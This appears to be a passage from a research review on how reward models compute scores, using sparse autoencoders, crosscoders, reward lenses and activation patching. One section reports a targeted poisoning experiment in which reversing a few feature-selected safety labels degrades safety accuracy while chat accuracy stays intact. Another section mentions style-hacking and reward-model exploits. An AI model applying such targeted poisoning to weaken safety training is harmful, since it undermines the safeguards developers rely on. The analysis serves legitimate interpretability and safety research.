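SARM's design allows a developer to change how it treats a feature by editing one number. If the developer multiplies the weight w_i by a constant k, the reward for a response changes by

(k − 1) × w_i × f_i

Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards for the correct responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for all other responses hardly changed.

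Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, since editing the weight of an inactive feature can't change the score. But the unaffected group included bad responses to the same safety prompts, so the feature can't simply detect a dangerous topic, which good and bad responses would share. It might detect refusals, which would make it an input feature, or it might track something closer to approval of safe behaviour. Changing its weight has the same effect in both cases, so the edit can't distinguish between them.

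An ordinary reward model may have no separate weight for safety to edit. If an earlier layer has combined safety with other qualities, increasing the head's weight on one direction will affect all of them.

Pretrained SAEs can also be useful without a special architecture. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method for correcting reward models that favour certain kinds of formatting. The method uses pairs of responses written to differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model runs, without retraining it. This depends on the features having stayed close enough to their original directions for an SAE trained on a language model to find them in the reward model. That may be a safer assumption for formatting than for qualities that preference training changes more heavily.

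### Preference training limited to existing features

If a language model already has the features that matter, a reward model might not be necessary. Riggs and Brinkmann raised the possibility of finding the honesty feature in a chatbot and turning it up, instead of finding one in a reward model and using it to train the chatbot.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) introduces FSRL, a method that trains a small additional network, called an adapter, to turn a model's existing SAE features up or down. The researchers trained an adapter for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Because the adapter could only adjust existing features, it had to satisfy the preferences using concepts already in the SAE's dictionary.

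The training loss fell, but mostly through changes to features for style and presentation rather than features for concepts such as honesty. The researchers call this "style-hacking". The model's text also became less coherent, and removing the style features reversed only part of the damage.

The result gives the conjecture limited support. Existing features were enough to satisfy much of the training objective, but not while keeping the text coherent. It isn't clear whether the incoherence came from the preference data or from the restriction to SAE features, which capture a model's activations imperfectly. The result also may not apply to reward models, because FSRL changes what a language model writes, and a feature useful for writing well-formatted answers is not necessarily the one a reward model uses to recognise them.

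### What ordinary reward models inherit

SparseRM and SARM show that developers can build a competent reward model largely from features that a language model already has. They don't show that ordinary reward models work this way, because the researchers designed both models so that the score depends on an existing dictionary of features. Training an ordinary reward model has no such restriction, and might add new features even where the existing ones would be enough.

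Evidence from ordinary models suggests that preference training does not build its features mostly from scratch. If it did, the choice of base model should matter little, but Malik and colleagues found that it mattered a good deal when they trained 120 reward models for their work on RewardBench 2. With the same combined set of preference data, their best reward model made from the instruction-tuned Llama 8B scored 72.8, while one made from the version without instruction tuning scored 64.9. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the scores were 73.3 and 68.2. The reward models evidently kept something useful from instruction tuning that the preference pairs did not supply.

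Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text from their own base models. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models. Reward models made from Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family of models the Allen Institute for AI developed from Llama) then ranked the responses. Each group of reward models ranked the output of its own base model or model family higher than the other groups did. This preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

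All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain the lean. The cause might be, for example, that a reward model and its base model treat similar answers as normal. But the rankings don't identify the features responsible.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models also inherit preferences about particular values. They gave ten open reward models made from Llama or Gemma prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had compared a Gemma model and a Llama model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest rewards to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations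 of "Freedom".

To test this more systematically, the researchers used 54 prompts and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The models therefore weren't just rewarding familiar words, which would have raised the rank of a word like "success" for both kinds of prompt. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models had the same sign for both kinds of prompt, so those results may come from the models scoring certain words higher regardless of the prompt.

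Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models. They looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words as answers and found the same pattern, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions with pretraining only. They also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, in the same way as the reward that DPO defines. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, their score for the token is

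½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor prevents very rare tokens from dominating. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 gets a score of about 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log ratio, 6.9 instead of 1.4, but its score is nearly zero. On the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

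They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical settings and varied the source and amount of preference data. The difference persisted, and they call it surprisingly durable.

A reward model normally gets a new head, so an inherited bias toward "Freedom" must have reached the reward through the backbone. Preference training therefore didn't erase the old representations and build new ones from scratch.

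This result may not generalise far, though. Preference datasets contain mostly full-length answers, so preference training may have barely changed how the model scores one-word replies. A reward model could keep its base model's preferences among those replies and still have built new features for judging longer responses. The inherited preferences could also pass through an evaluative variable, which can't be determined from scores alone.

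### Comparing the two models directly

To find out how much a reward model has added, researchers would need to match its features with those of its base model. Marks and colleagues suggested one way to do this in 2023, which was to train an SAE to read the base model's activations and reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations on the same text. Researchers now use a related tool called a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models:

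h_base ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

h_tuned ≈ f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

Each feature has the same strength in both lines but a separate direction in each model, d in the base model and d′ in the fine-tuned one. If d is long and d′ is close to zero, only the base model has the feature, and if the reverse is true, the feature appeared during fine-tuning. If both are long, the angle between them shows whether the feature has rotated.

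*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare language models before and after preference training. It sorts features by whether they appear in only the base model, only the trained model, or both. It then divides the shared features by whether training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected them.

These categories would suit a reward model well. Under direct weighing, most scoring features would be shared with the base model and keep their directions. Under reshaping, they would still be shared, but their directions would change, often towards or away from w. An evaluative variable that preference training built from scratch would appear only in the reward model and lie close to w at the last layer. If the base model already had such a variable, perhaps as a general sense of good and bad, it would be shared.

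Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a reward model and its base model, although the weights of suitable pairs are public, including the Skywork model that Nadaf studied and the Llama 3.1 model it was made from.

Whether a crosscoder shows new features or reused ones can depend on its design. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares a language model that learned to use software tools through reinforcement learning with its base model. The researchers trained 12 ordinary crosscoders and 36 that reserve part of the dictionary for each model. When they mapped the feature directions from one of the 36, the features exclusive to each model formed their own clusters. In the map from an ordinary crosscoder of the same size, the features that leaned towards one model were mixed in with the shared ones. The two types reconstructed the activations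 equally well on average, so reconstruction quality gives no reason to prefer one map to the other.

Anyone who tried this on a reward model would therefore need to check that new features appear under more than one design. They would also need to ablate those features to test whether they affect the score.

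## Which internal features raise or lower the score?

Researchers can use ablation to find which features affect a reward model's scores, without comparing it with its base model. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann did this for the reward model made from GPT-J. The reward model was trained on HH, a set of about 160,000 preference pairs that Anthropic published to train helpful and harmless assistants.

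Brinkmann trained SAEs on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 of the model's 28 layers, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH dialogue. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. The researchers looked for features that affected the reward, using the 2,000 HH pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed most in reward.

### Attribution patching

Ablating each feature of one SAE separately would take 32,000 forward passes for each batch of text, so Riggs and Brinkmann began with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these ablations at once.

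The reward model first scores a response in the normal way, and the SAE gives the strength f_i of each feature at each token. A backward pass then calculates the gradient g, which measures how fast the reward would change if the hidden state at that token changed slightly. Feature i adds f_i d_i to the hidden state, so the slope of the reward with respect to the feature's strength is g · d_i. Removing the feature lowers its strength by f_i, which gives the estimate

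change in reward ≈ −f_i (g · d_i)

For a feature with a strength of 50 and a slope of −0.02, the estimated change is +1.0. One forward and one backward pass are enough to calculate this for every feature at every token. If we ignore normalisation, g equals w at the last layer, and the formula gives the feature's contribution to the reward with the sign reversed. In earlier layers, g also reflects what the later layers do with the feature.

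The estimate can be wrong if the slope changes as the feature shrinks to zero. Suppose the reward falls by one point as a feature's strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays constant at higher strengths. At a strength of 4 the slope is zero, so the estimate is also zero, although removing the feature would raise the reward by one point. Riggs and Brinkmann reduced this error with integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope over several strengths between the actual value and zero. In this example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 are −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, −0.25, by the change in strength, −4, gives the correct answer of +1.

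The researchers used four such steps, kept the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, and ablated each one to measure its true effect. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000 features. Most features did not matter for the reward.

### What changed the reward

One feature in layer 12 fired on the word "know" after "I don't". In one HH pair, it was active on the response that the annotator had chosen. Removing it raised that response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and had no effect on the rejected response, where the feature was inactive. The increase of 1.23 is large for this model, because the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in its training data is 1.36. But this was one of the examples on which the feature had the greatest effect.

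In a test that Riggs and Brinkmann wrote themselves, the response "I don't know" got a reward of −7.19. The statement that Paris is the capital of France scored higher, and so did a "yo mama" joke. Ending a response with punctuation also raised the reward.

The model penalised web addresses heavily, and the separate features for parts of an address each lowered the reward. A response with a made-up address scored below one that gave an irrelevant fact about Paris.

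Repetition lowered the reward too. The researchers tested this on five questions, with several paraphrases of each answer, by ablating the features that fired on repeated text. Ablating them raised the reward most for responses that repeated something word for word, slightly for those that repeated it in different words, and not at all for the control responses. This is good evidence that the model uses these features to detect and penalise repetition.

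Adding the polite phrases "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably. One of the features responsible fired on "No problem!" only if it came after "Thank you", so it depended on context as well as on the words. Responses also scored higher if they told the user "You're right" and admitted to being wrong. This held for questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

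Some features did not behave as their labels suggested. Several fired on film titles and the names of famous people, but the researchers couldn't use them to write responses that scored differently. Riggs later suspected that these features were actually responding to items in a list. He also reported many features that seemed to fit the goal of being helpful, such as ones for staying on topic and correct grammar, but described them in much less detail than the odd ones.

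### Why ablation left part of the effect

Ablating the features rarely removed the whole effect on reward. When Riggs and Brinkmann ablated four features for the polite exchange, only two of the altered answers fell back to the reward of the plain answer. Three features for conceding that the user was right accounted for only part of the increase in reward. Ablating the five most important URL features did not raise the reward of responses with made-up URLs to that of the irrelevant fact.

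In some of these comparisons, removing a feature shouldn't close the whole gap. A response that says "I don't know" also fails to answer the question, so it should still score lower than an answer even without the feature for that phrase. The polite exchange is a fairer test because both responses give the same answer.

Another likely cause is that the model holds the same information in more than one place. Suppose either of two URL features is enough to trigger a one-point penalty. Removing one leaves the reward unchanged, and only removing both raises it. A search that ablates features one at a time would therefore miss both. The second copy might be another feature at the same layer or the same kind of feature at another token. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examines SAE features for chatbot personas, argues that ablation understates a feature's role because a language model can recover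 from one token what was removed at another. The same could happen in a reward model, where the scored token can attend to every earlier token.

Part of the URL penalty may also lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, which no ablation of its features can reveal.

This problem was worst in the later layers, where the SAEs had poorer training statistics and less interpretable features. At layer 20, the SAE left a large share of the variance unexplained, although its reconstructions had a high cosine with the original activations. Riggs and Brinkmann found this combination odd, but it can happen if all the hidden states share a large component. Suppose the shared component has length 10, and the component that varies from text to text has length 3 and is at right angles to it. An SAE that reproduced only the shared component would have a cosine of 10/√109, or 0.96, with the original and would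 explain none of the variance. It would be useless for studying preferences, because the shared component cancels when two responses are compared. It is unclear whether this happened at layer 20.

*SteerRM* reports a similar decline in reward models made from Llama 3.1 8B. The base model's SAEs reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in layers 0 to 9. Replacing the activations in those layers with reconstructions changed the reward by a fairly steady 0.65 to 1.14 points. Beyond layer 9, the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude and the changes in reward became erratic. *SteerRM* attributes this to the later layers having diverged from the base model during preference training. That may be part of the cause, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because Riggs and Brinkmann trained their SAEs on the reward model itself and still got poor results in later layers.

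Riggs and Brinkmann proposed training SAEs to preserve reward differences as well as activations. The dictionary would then have to include whatever the later layers use to produce the score, even if it accounts for little of the total variance in the activations. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in SARM by making the reward a sum of SAE features, but this works only for a model built that way.

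### Is GPT-J too weak a model to learn from?

Commenters on the GPT-J study were surprised at how superficial the features were. One asked whether SAEs can only find simple features or whether preference learning "is really just that dumb". Riggs blamed GPT-J, which he thought had learned a lot of silly features. He said he would be very surprised to find the same problems in the reward model behind ChatGPT.

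Another commenter, nostalgebraist, looked for the cause in the data by counting phrases in HH:

| Text | Pairs with it only in the chosen response | Pairs with it only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

With no other information about a response, a model would minimise the Bradley-Terry loss by subtracting log(940/199), or about 1.55 points, for a web address and log(230/165), or about 0.33, for "I don't know". The data therefore justify penalising web addresses, but the 1.23-point effect of the "I don't know" feature is nearly four times what the counts alone would justify. That feature may also have been a proxy for other faults of unhelpful answers, or the example may have been extreme.

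As nostalgebraist also pointed out, the response with the web address still won in 199 pairs. The reward model might get these pairs wrong, or it might get them right, either because other features outweigh the URL feature or because the URL feature stays inactive. If it stays inactive, the conditions that activate it are more complicated than its label implies. Checking which features were active on these pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

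The comment also suggested that the handwritten test responses may be unlike anything in the training data. Riggs agreed that this was probably true of the polite exchange. As far as he knew, the assistant in HH never thanked itself and then replied, and it said things like "My pleasure" only after the user had thanked it. The reward model may have learned a sensible rule about answering thanks and applied it where it made no sense. Riggs also acknowledged that the HH labels are inconsistent and that the model doesn't separate chosen from rejected responses very well.

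Models newer than GPT-J still have some of these weaknesses, including sensitivity to superficial cues. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested several, including two from Skywork's second generation. When the researchers added a sentence of approval to the worse response in a pair and a warning to the better one, the models often reversed their preference. Some sensitivity to such sentences is reasonable, since people might well dislike a response that ends by warning them not to trust it.

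A third commenter asked what the SAEs added, since developers already find flaws by reading high-scoring responses, guessing a cause, such as length or politeness, and testing the guess with edited text. Riggs did not expect his method to be good at finding unknown flaws across a large dataset, but he thought features help isolate a cause once someone has a hypothesis. For example, someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length might also remove the final full stop, which itself affects the reward. The SAE would reveal this second change.

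In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a classifier given SAE features from layer 12 recognised altered pairs more reliably than one given the raw hidden states. *SteerRM* removed ten features for Markdown formatting, such as the asterisks that mark bold text, from six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points when the incorrect response had the better formatting, but it fell by 5.1 points when the correct response did, because the models could no longer use formatting as a shortcut.

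For comparison, *SteerRM* tested a method without SAEs that subtracted the average difference between the hidden states of formatted and plain responses. This lowered overall accuracy from 66–71% to 47–60%. The method was rather crude, since it subtracted the same vector from every response, whether or not the response had any formatting. Neither experiment tested the commenter's own suggestion, which doesn't use activations.

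### Safety features in SAFER

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked features by their relation to the annotators' choices instead of by their effect on the reward. They trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. For each model, they then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, using first web text and then the last token of each sentence in the preference data.

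For each feature, they added up its strength over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from ranking highly by chance. If C is 400, a feature with totals of 900 and 300 gets a score of 0.375. A rare feature with totals of 9 and 3 has the same ratio, but its score is only 0.015.

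GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features that got a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

The features more active in chosen responses included ones for data privacy, avoiding harmful stereotypes and refusing to help with illegal acts. Those more active in rejected responses included ones for insulting language and cybercrime. Most of this is unsurprising, but two features have labels that seem to contradict their scores.

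The top-ranked feature is labeled as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of 0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. It may fire when a response names a harmful subject in order to decline or criticise it. The other feature is labeled "harmful or unsafe content" and was more active in rejected responses, but according to its descriptions, it fires on text about respect, consent and avoiding violence. In one example, the rejected response refused to give tips for an attack in a video game, so this feature may partly detect needless moralising. Both labels give the topic but omit how the response treats it.

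Ranking features by their activations doesn't use the reward, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that activation patterns alone don't establish a causal role. *SparseRM* found features that separate chosen from rejected responses in ordinary language models, which have no scalar head. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses a similar ranking for a different purpose, comparing SAE features on normal reasoning steps with those on steps that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

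Shi and colleagues ran one small causal test, using a feature for discouraging violence, hate speech and other harmful behaviour. They multiplied its strength by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. Rewards for the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 on the safety pairs and 0.02 on the chat pairs. The feature therefore affects the score, at least at unusually high strengths. Multiplying by five adds four times the normal strength, so if the effect is linear, the feature contributes about 0.26 points to the chosen safety responses at its normal strength. The chat rewards changed little, mostly because the feature was inactive on those pairs. The researchers don't give an average for the rejected safety responses, but in one pair the chosen response's reward rose from 4.72 to 5.94 while the rejected one's stayed the same.

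### Using the features to change the training data

Shi and colleagues also used their 32 features to select preference pairs. In a poisoning experiment, they reversed the labels on a small share of the pairs and trained new reward models. In a denoising experiment, they removed pairs whose labels seemed to work against safety. For comparison, they selected pairs at random or by the reward gap between the two responses. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the safety and chat parts of the RewardBench test.

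| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% reversed, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% reversed, by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% reversed, by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 4% removed, at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 4% removed, by reward gap | 92.8 | 88.8 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
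| 4% removed, by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Poisoning training pairs chosen using features lowered safety accuracy by about 20 points and left chat accuracy intact, whereas choosing pairs by reward gap lowered both. Choosing them by GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly affected safety. The features evidently identified the pairs from which the reward models learned about safety.

Denoising had a much smaller effect. Selecting pairs by their features gave better safety accuracy than selecting them at random at all five removal rates and both model sizes, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Some of the low-ranked pairs had sensible labels. In one, a user asked how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The chosen response gave writing advice, and the rejected one refused to help with poisoning living beings. A reward model needs pairs like this to learn when a refusal is wrong, and Shi and colleagues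 acknowledge that removing too much data discards informative borderline cases.

These experiments are better evidence about the data than about how a reward model calculates its score. The researchers used the SAE only to sort the pairs, then trained new reward models from the original Llama models. Any other method that picked out the same pairs would have had the same effect, whether or not it used features that alter the reward.

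### Do content detectors support direct weighing?

Nearly all the features in these studies detect content, such as a web address, a repeated sentence or a refusal, which is what the direct-weighing account predicts for scoring features. For example, the refusal feature in *SAFER* was more active on a response that refused to explain how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon than on the helpful response that the annotator preferred. It seems to detect refusals whether or not they are justified, whereas an evaluative variable should have been lower for the worse response.

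The formatting features in *SteerRM* are also consistent with direct weighing. The researchers identified these features in a Skywork model, then removed the same features from a reward model made from Tulu. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the incorrect response had the better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct response did. They concluded that the models share the features but rely on them to different degrees.

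However, all of these features come from layers before the last one. The "I don't know" feature is in layer 12 of 28, and the features in *SAFER* are three-quarters of the way through the network. *SteerRM* found most of its formatting features in layers 1 to 3, but it searched only the first ten layers. If a model computes an evaluative variable in a later layer, as Model B does, ablating an earlier content feature would still change the score. The results therefore rule out a model that computes its evaluation without using recognisable content, but they don't show whether the head weighs the content features directly. To find out, researchers would need good features from the last few layers, where SAEs have worked least well.

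The choice of examples also favoured crude features. Riggs and Brinkmann searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, or about 1.3% of the data. In these pairs, one response probably has an obvious fault that a simple detector can catch. When two competent answers differ slightly in accuracy or tone, the model may use features that are harder to label. The handwritten tests had the same limitation, since they were all under 100 tokens and mostly varied one conspicuous phrase.

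Both studies also gave less attention to the features most likely to be evaluative. A feature for the overall quality of a response would differ strongly between chosen and rejected responses, so it would rank highly in *SAFER*. But it would not be specific to safety, so GPT-4o would probably rate it below 5 and the researchers would discard it. Riggs and Brinkmann reported that some of the features with the largest effects on the reward were active on nearly all text, as an evaluative variable would be. They suggested setting these aside to find features that were easier to interpret. The always-active features may have another function, such as representing a few unusually large entries of the hidden state. Riggs and Brinkmann released their SAEs and code, so other researchers could test whether the strength of any of these features rises and falls with the reward across unrelated kinds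 of response.

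## At what depth does recognising a response turn into scoring it?

Riggs and Brinkmann found features for web addresses and for "I don't know" in the middle layers of their reward model, but the scalar head computes the reward from the last layer only. Somewhere in between, the network has to move this information onto the reward direction. SAEs reconstruct the late layers badly, so they are little help in finding where this happens.

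Nadaf's methods compare everything with a single vector, w, so they need no dictionary of features. Nadaf tested them on the Skywork model and ArmoRM, which have 32 layers each, using preference pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

### Projecting every layer onto the reward direction

The head computes w · h + b from the last hidden state. We can apply the same formula to the hidden state at the scored token after any earlier layer ℓ, as though the network had stopped there:

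r_ℓ = w · h_ℓ + b

Nadaf calls this the reward lens. It adapts the logit lens, which applies a language model's unembedding matrix to its intermediate layers to see which next token they favour. For a preference pair, the quantity of interest is the margin between the two responses:

m_ℓ = w · (h_ℓ of chosen − h_ℓ of rejected)

The margin at the last layer equals the difference in reward, apart from normalisation. Nadaf recorded the first layer at which the margin reached half its final value, as a fraction of the network's depth. Suppose the margin is 1 after layer 24, 2 after layer 28, 3.5 after layer 29 and 6 after layer 32, the last layer. It passes the halfway mark of 3 at layer 29, a depth of about 0.9.

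The table gives the average depth for each quality, with the standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final margin.

| Quality | Depth, Skywork | Final margin, Skywork | Depth, ArmoRM | Final margin, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
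| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, half of the margin typically appears only in the last three or four layers, whichever quality the pairs test. ArmoRM's margins form earlier and vary much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multi-objective design.

The differences in ArmoRM's average depth may come from how the method measures depth. The average falls as the final margin shrinks, from 0.78 for the largest margin to 0.64 for the smallest. The method records the first time the margin reaches half its final value, and when the final value is tiny, the margin can easily reach half of it by chance. If the final margin is 0.02, a fluctuation of 0.01 in layer 10 counts as the halfway point, even if it disappears by layer 12. Four averages aren't enough to confirm this explanation, but recording the last crossing instead of the first would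 be a simple check.

The ArmoRM projection also doesn't measure ArmoRM's actual reward. The model has no single reward direction, so Nadaf averaged the directions for its 19 qualities and left out the prompt-dependent weights. Skywork is the better test case because it has an ordinary scalar head.

### Can early layers be read this way?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the logit lens assumes an intermediate hidden state is already in the format the output layer uses. The reward lens makes the same assumption, so a small margin at layer 16 could mean either that the model has not evaluated the response yet or that its evaluation lies along a direction that w doesn't measure.

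Suppose layer 16 computes an evaluative variable and writes it in a direction orthogonal to w, and the MLP in layer 32 copies it onto w. The margin would be zero until the last layer, although the model would have finished evaluating the response halfway through. The 0.90 for Skywork is therefore the depth at which the score reaches the reward direction, and the evaluation itself could happen earlier.

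The size of the hidden state could also distort the result. Hidden states in transformers usually grow from layer to layer, and Nadaf projected the intermediate layers without the final normalisation step, so the margin along almost any direction might be largest near the end. He reports that applying the normalisation at every layer hardly changes the depths, which eases this concern. But he doesn't compare w with other directions. Repeating the calculation with random vectors in place of w would show how much of the late rise is related to the reward.

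The tuned lens is a partial remedy for language models. It trains a separate translation for each layer so that its output matches the model's final prediction. The equivalent for a reward model would train a separate direction w_ℓ for each layer to predict the final reward. If w_16 predicted the reward nearly as well as w does at the last layer, the information needed to predict it would be present by layer 16.

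Even then, we wouldn't know whether the model had combined the information into an evaluation, because the trained direction w_16 could be combining it instead. If layer 16 held separate features for a URL, harmful advice and answering the question, w_16 could weigh them just as the head in Model A does.

### The last MLPs

Attribution shows which components write the score onto w. If a_ℓ and m_ℓ now stand for what the attention block and the MLP in layer ℓ add to the stream at the scored token, and h_0 is the token's initial encoding, then, ignoring normalisation,

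r = w · h_0 + Σ (w · a_ℓ + w · m_ℓ) + b

For a model with 32 layers, this splits the reward exactly into 65 terms and the constant. Subtracting the rejected response's terms from the chosen response's terms gives each component's share of the margin.

Nadaf listed the ten components with the largest shares for each pair. In Skywork, the last layer's MLP was on the list for 198 or 199 of the 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, and the MLP just before it was on the list for at least 195. On one helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, the second-to-last 1.90 and the third-to-last 0.91. ArmoRM's last MLP was on the list for at least 192 of 200 pairs, but no other component appeared for more than 152.

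The margin after any layer is the running total of the shares so far, so a margin that rises mostly in the last few layers must come mostly from components in those layers. The shares therefore aren't independent evidence that scores form late, but they do show that MLPs contribute more than attention blocks. Attention has to bring the scored token information about the response, but in Skywork that information mostly seems to arrive in a form that w doesn't read until the MLPs convert it.

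Nadaf also compared the lists for different qualities, using Jaccard overlap. In Skywork, the overlap between any two qualities was 0.82 to 1.00, meaning their lists shared nine or all ten components. In ArmoRM, it was 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components. Two random lists of ten would usually share only one or two.

He takes the uniformly late formation in Skywork as consistent with a single preference mechanism near the output. The overlap in components may not support this, because a component is much larger than a feature. An MLP in a model of this size has thousands of internal units and can write many different directions. The same MLP might write one direction for harmful advice on a safety pair and another for factual errors on a correctness pair, in which case the two qualities would share a component but not a feature.

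Comparing the last MLP's outputs on safety pairs and correctness pairs would be more informative. If the difference between the outputs for chosen and rejected responses pointed in the same direction for both kinds of pair, the MLP would probably be writing a common evaluation. If the two differences had little in common apart from their components along w, it would be writing separate features that the head adds up.

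### Why patching points to the early layers

Nadaf next tested whether the reward depends on the components with the largest attributions. He patched each of the 64 attention blocks and MLPs in turn from the rejected response into the chosen one, then compared the components' rankings by patching effect and by attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

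| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the first two layers had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, followed by the attention block in the first layer, at 6.09. The late MLPs with the highest attributions had almost no effect. On the correctness pair, the largest effects came from three attention blocks between a quarter of the way and halfway through the network.

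Some disagreement is likely even with perfect measurements. Attribution counts only what a component writes directly onto w, so a URL detector in layer 12 could have zero attribution and still greatly affect the score if later layers turn its output into a penalty.

The near-zero effects of the late MLPs are harder to explain. Nadaf's explanation is that the network is redundant, so that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes. This could be true of an MLP in layer 25, but it can't be true of the last one, because only the normalisation step and the head come after it. If we ignore normalisation, replacing its output at the scored token has to change the reward by

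w · (m_32 of chosen − m_32 of rejected)

which is exactly its attribution, 5.60 points on the helpfulness pair. Normalisation rescales the result, but it would take a coincidence for the rescaling to cancel the change.

The appendix to *reward-lens* describes a detail that may explain this result. Responses usually differ in length, and Nadaf's procedure copies activations position by position up to the end of the shorter text. If the chosen text has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 80, the patch covers the first 80 positions, and the scored token, at position 120, keeps its original activation. The last MLP works on each token separately and no attention block follows it, so changes at the first 80 positions cannot reach the scored token. The reward therefore stays the same, however much the last MLP contributes to it.

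If the chosen text has 80 tokens and the rejected text is longer, the patch replaces the activation at the chosen text's last token, where the head computes the score, with the activation at the rejected text's 80th token, which is somewhere in the middle of the answer. The procedure copies the activation from one scored token to the other only if the two texts have the same length.

This problem affects early layers less, because later attention blocks can carry a change from any earlier position to the scored token. The procedure therefore favours early components over late ones. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the pairs he patched, so we can't be sure that this caused the result, but a longer chosen response would produce the near-zero effect he found for the last MLP.

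The early effects also look too large. In Skywork, the rewards of chosen and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs differ by 6.4 points on average, so replacing a chosen response entirely with a rejected one would change the reward by about that much. Yet patching a single MLP changed it by 30.31 points. The patched network was probably processing something unlike either response. The first MLP's output depends heavily on the word at each position, and two different answers rarely have the same word in the same place. The patch therefore combined the encoding of one word with the first MLP's output for another, throughout the answer.

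*From Approximation to Emergence* says that one of the main risks of patching is that it can produce hidden states unlike any in normal use, and that the method is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. Two inputs that differed in only one word, such as a right and a wrong date, would meet this condition and keep the lengths equal. Nadaf's software can check for abnormal activations, but he reports no results from that check for these patches.

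He also acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single preference pair. Patching all the components takes about half an hour per pair, while attribution takes ten seconds. The statistical tests treat the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show whether another helpfulness pair would give a similar result. The choice of statistic also matters. For correctness in ArmoRM, the rank correlation is +0.125, but the ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to extreme values, is +0.42.

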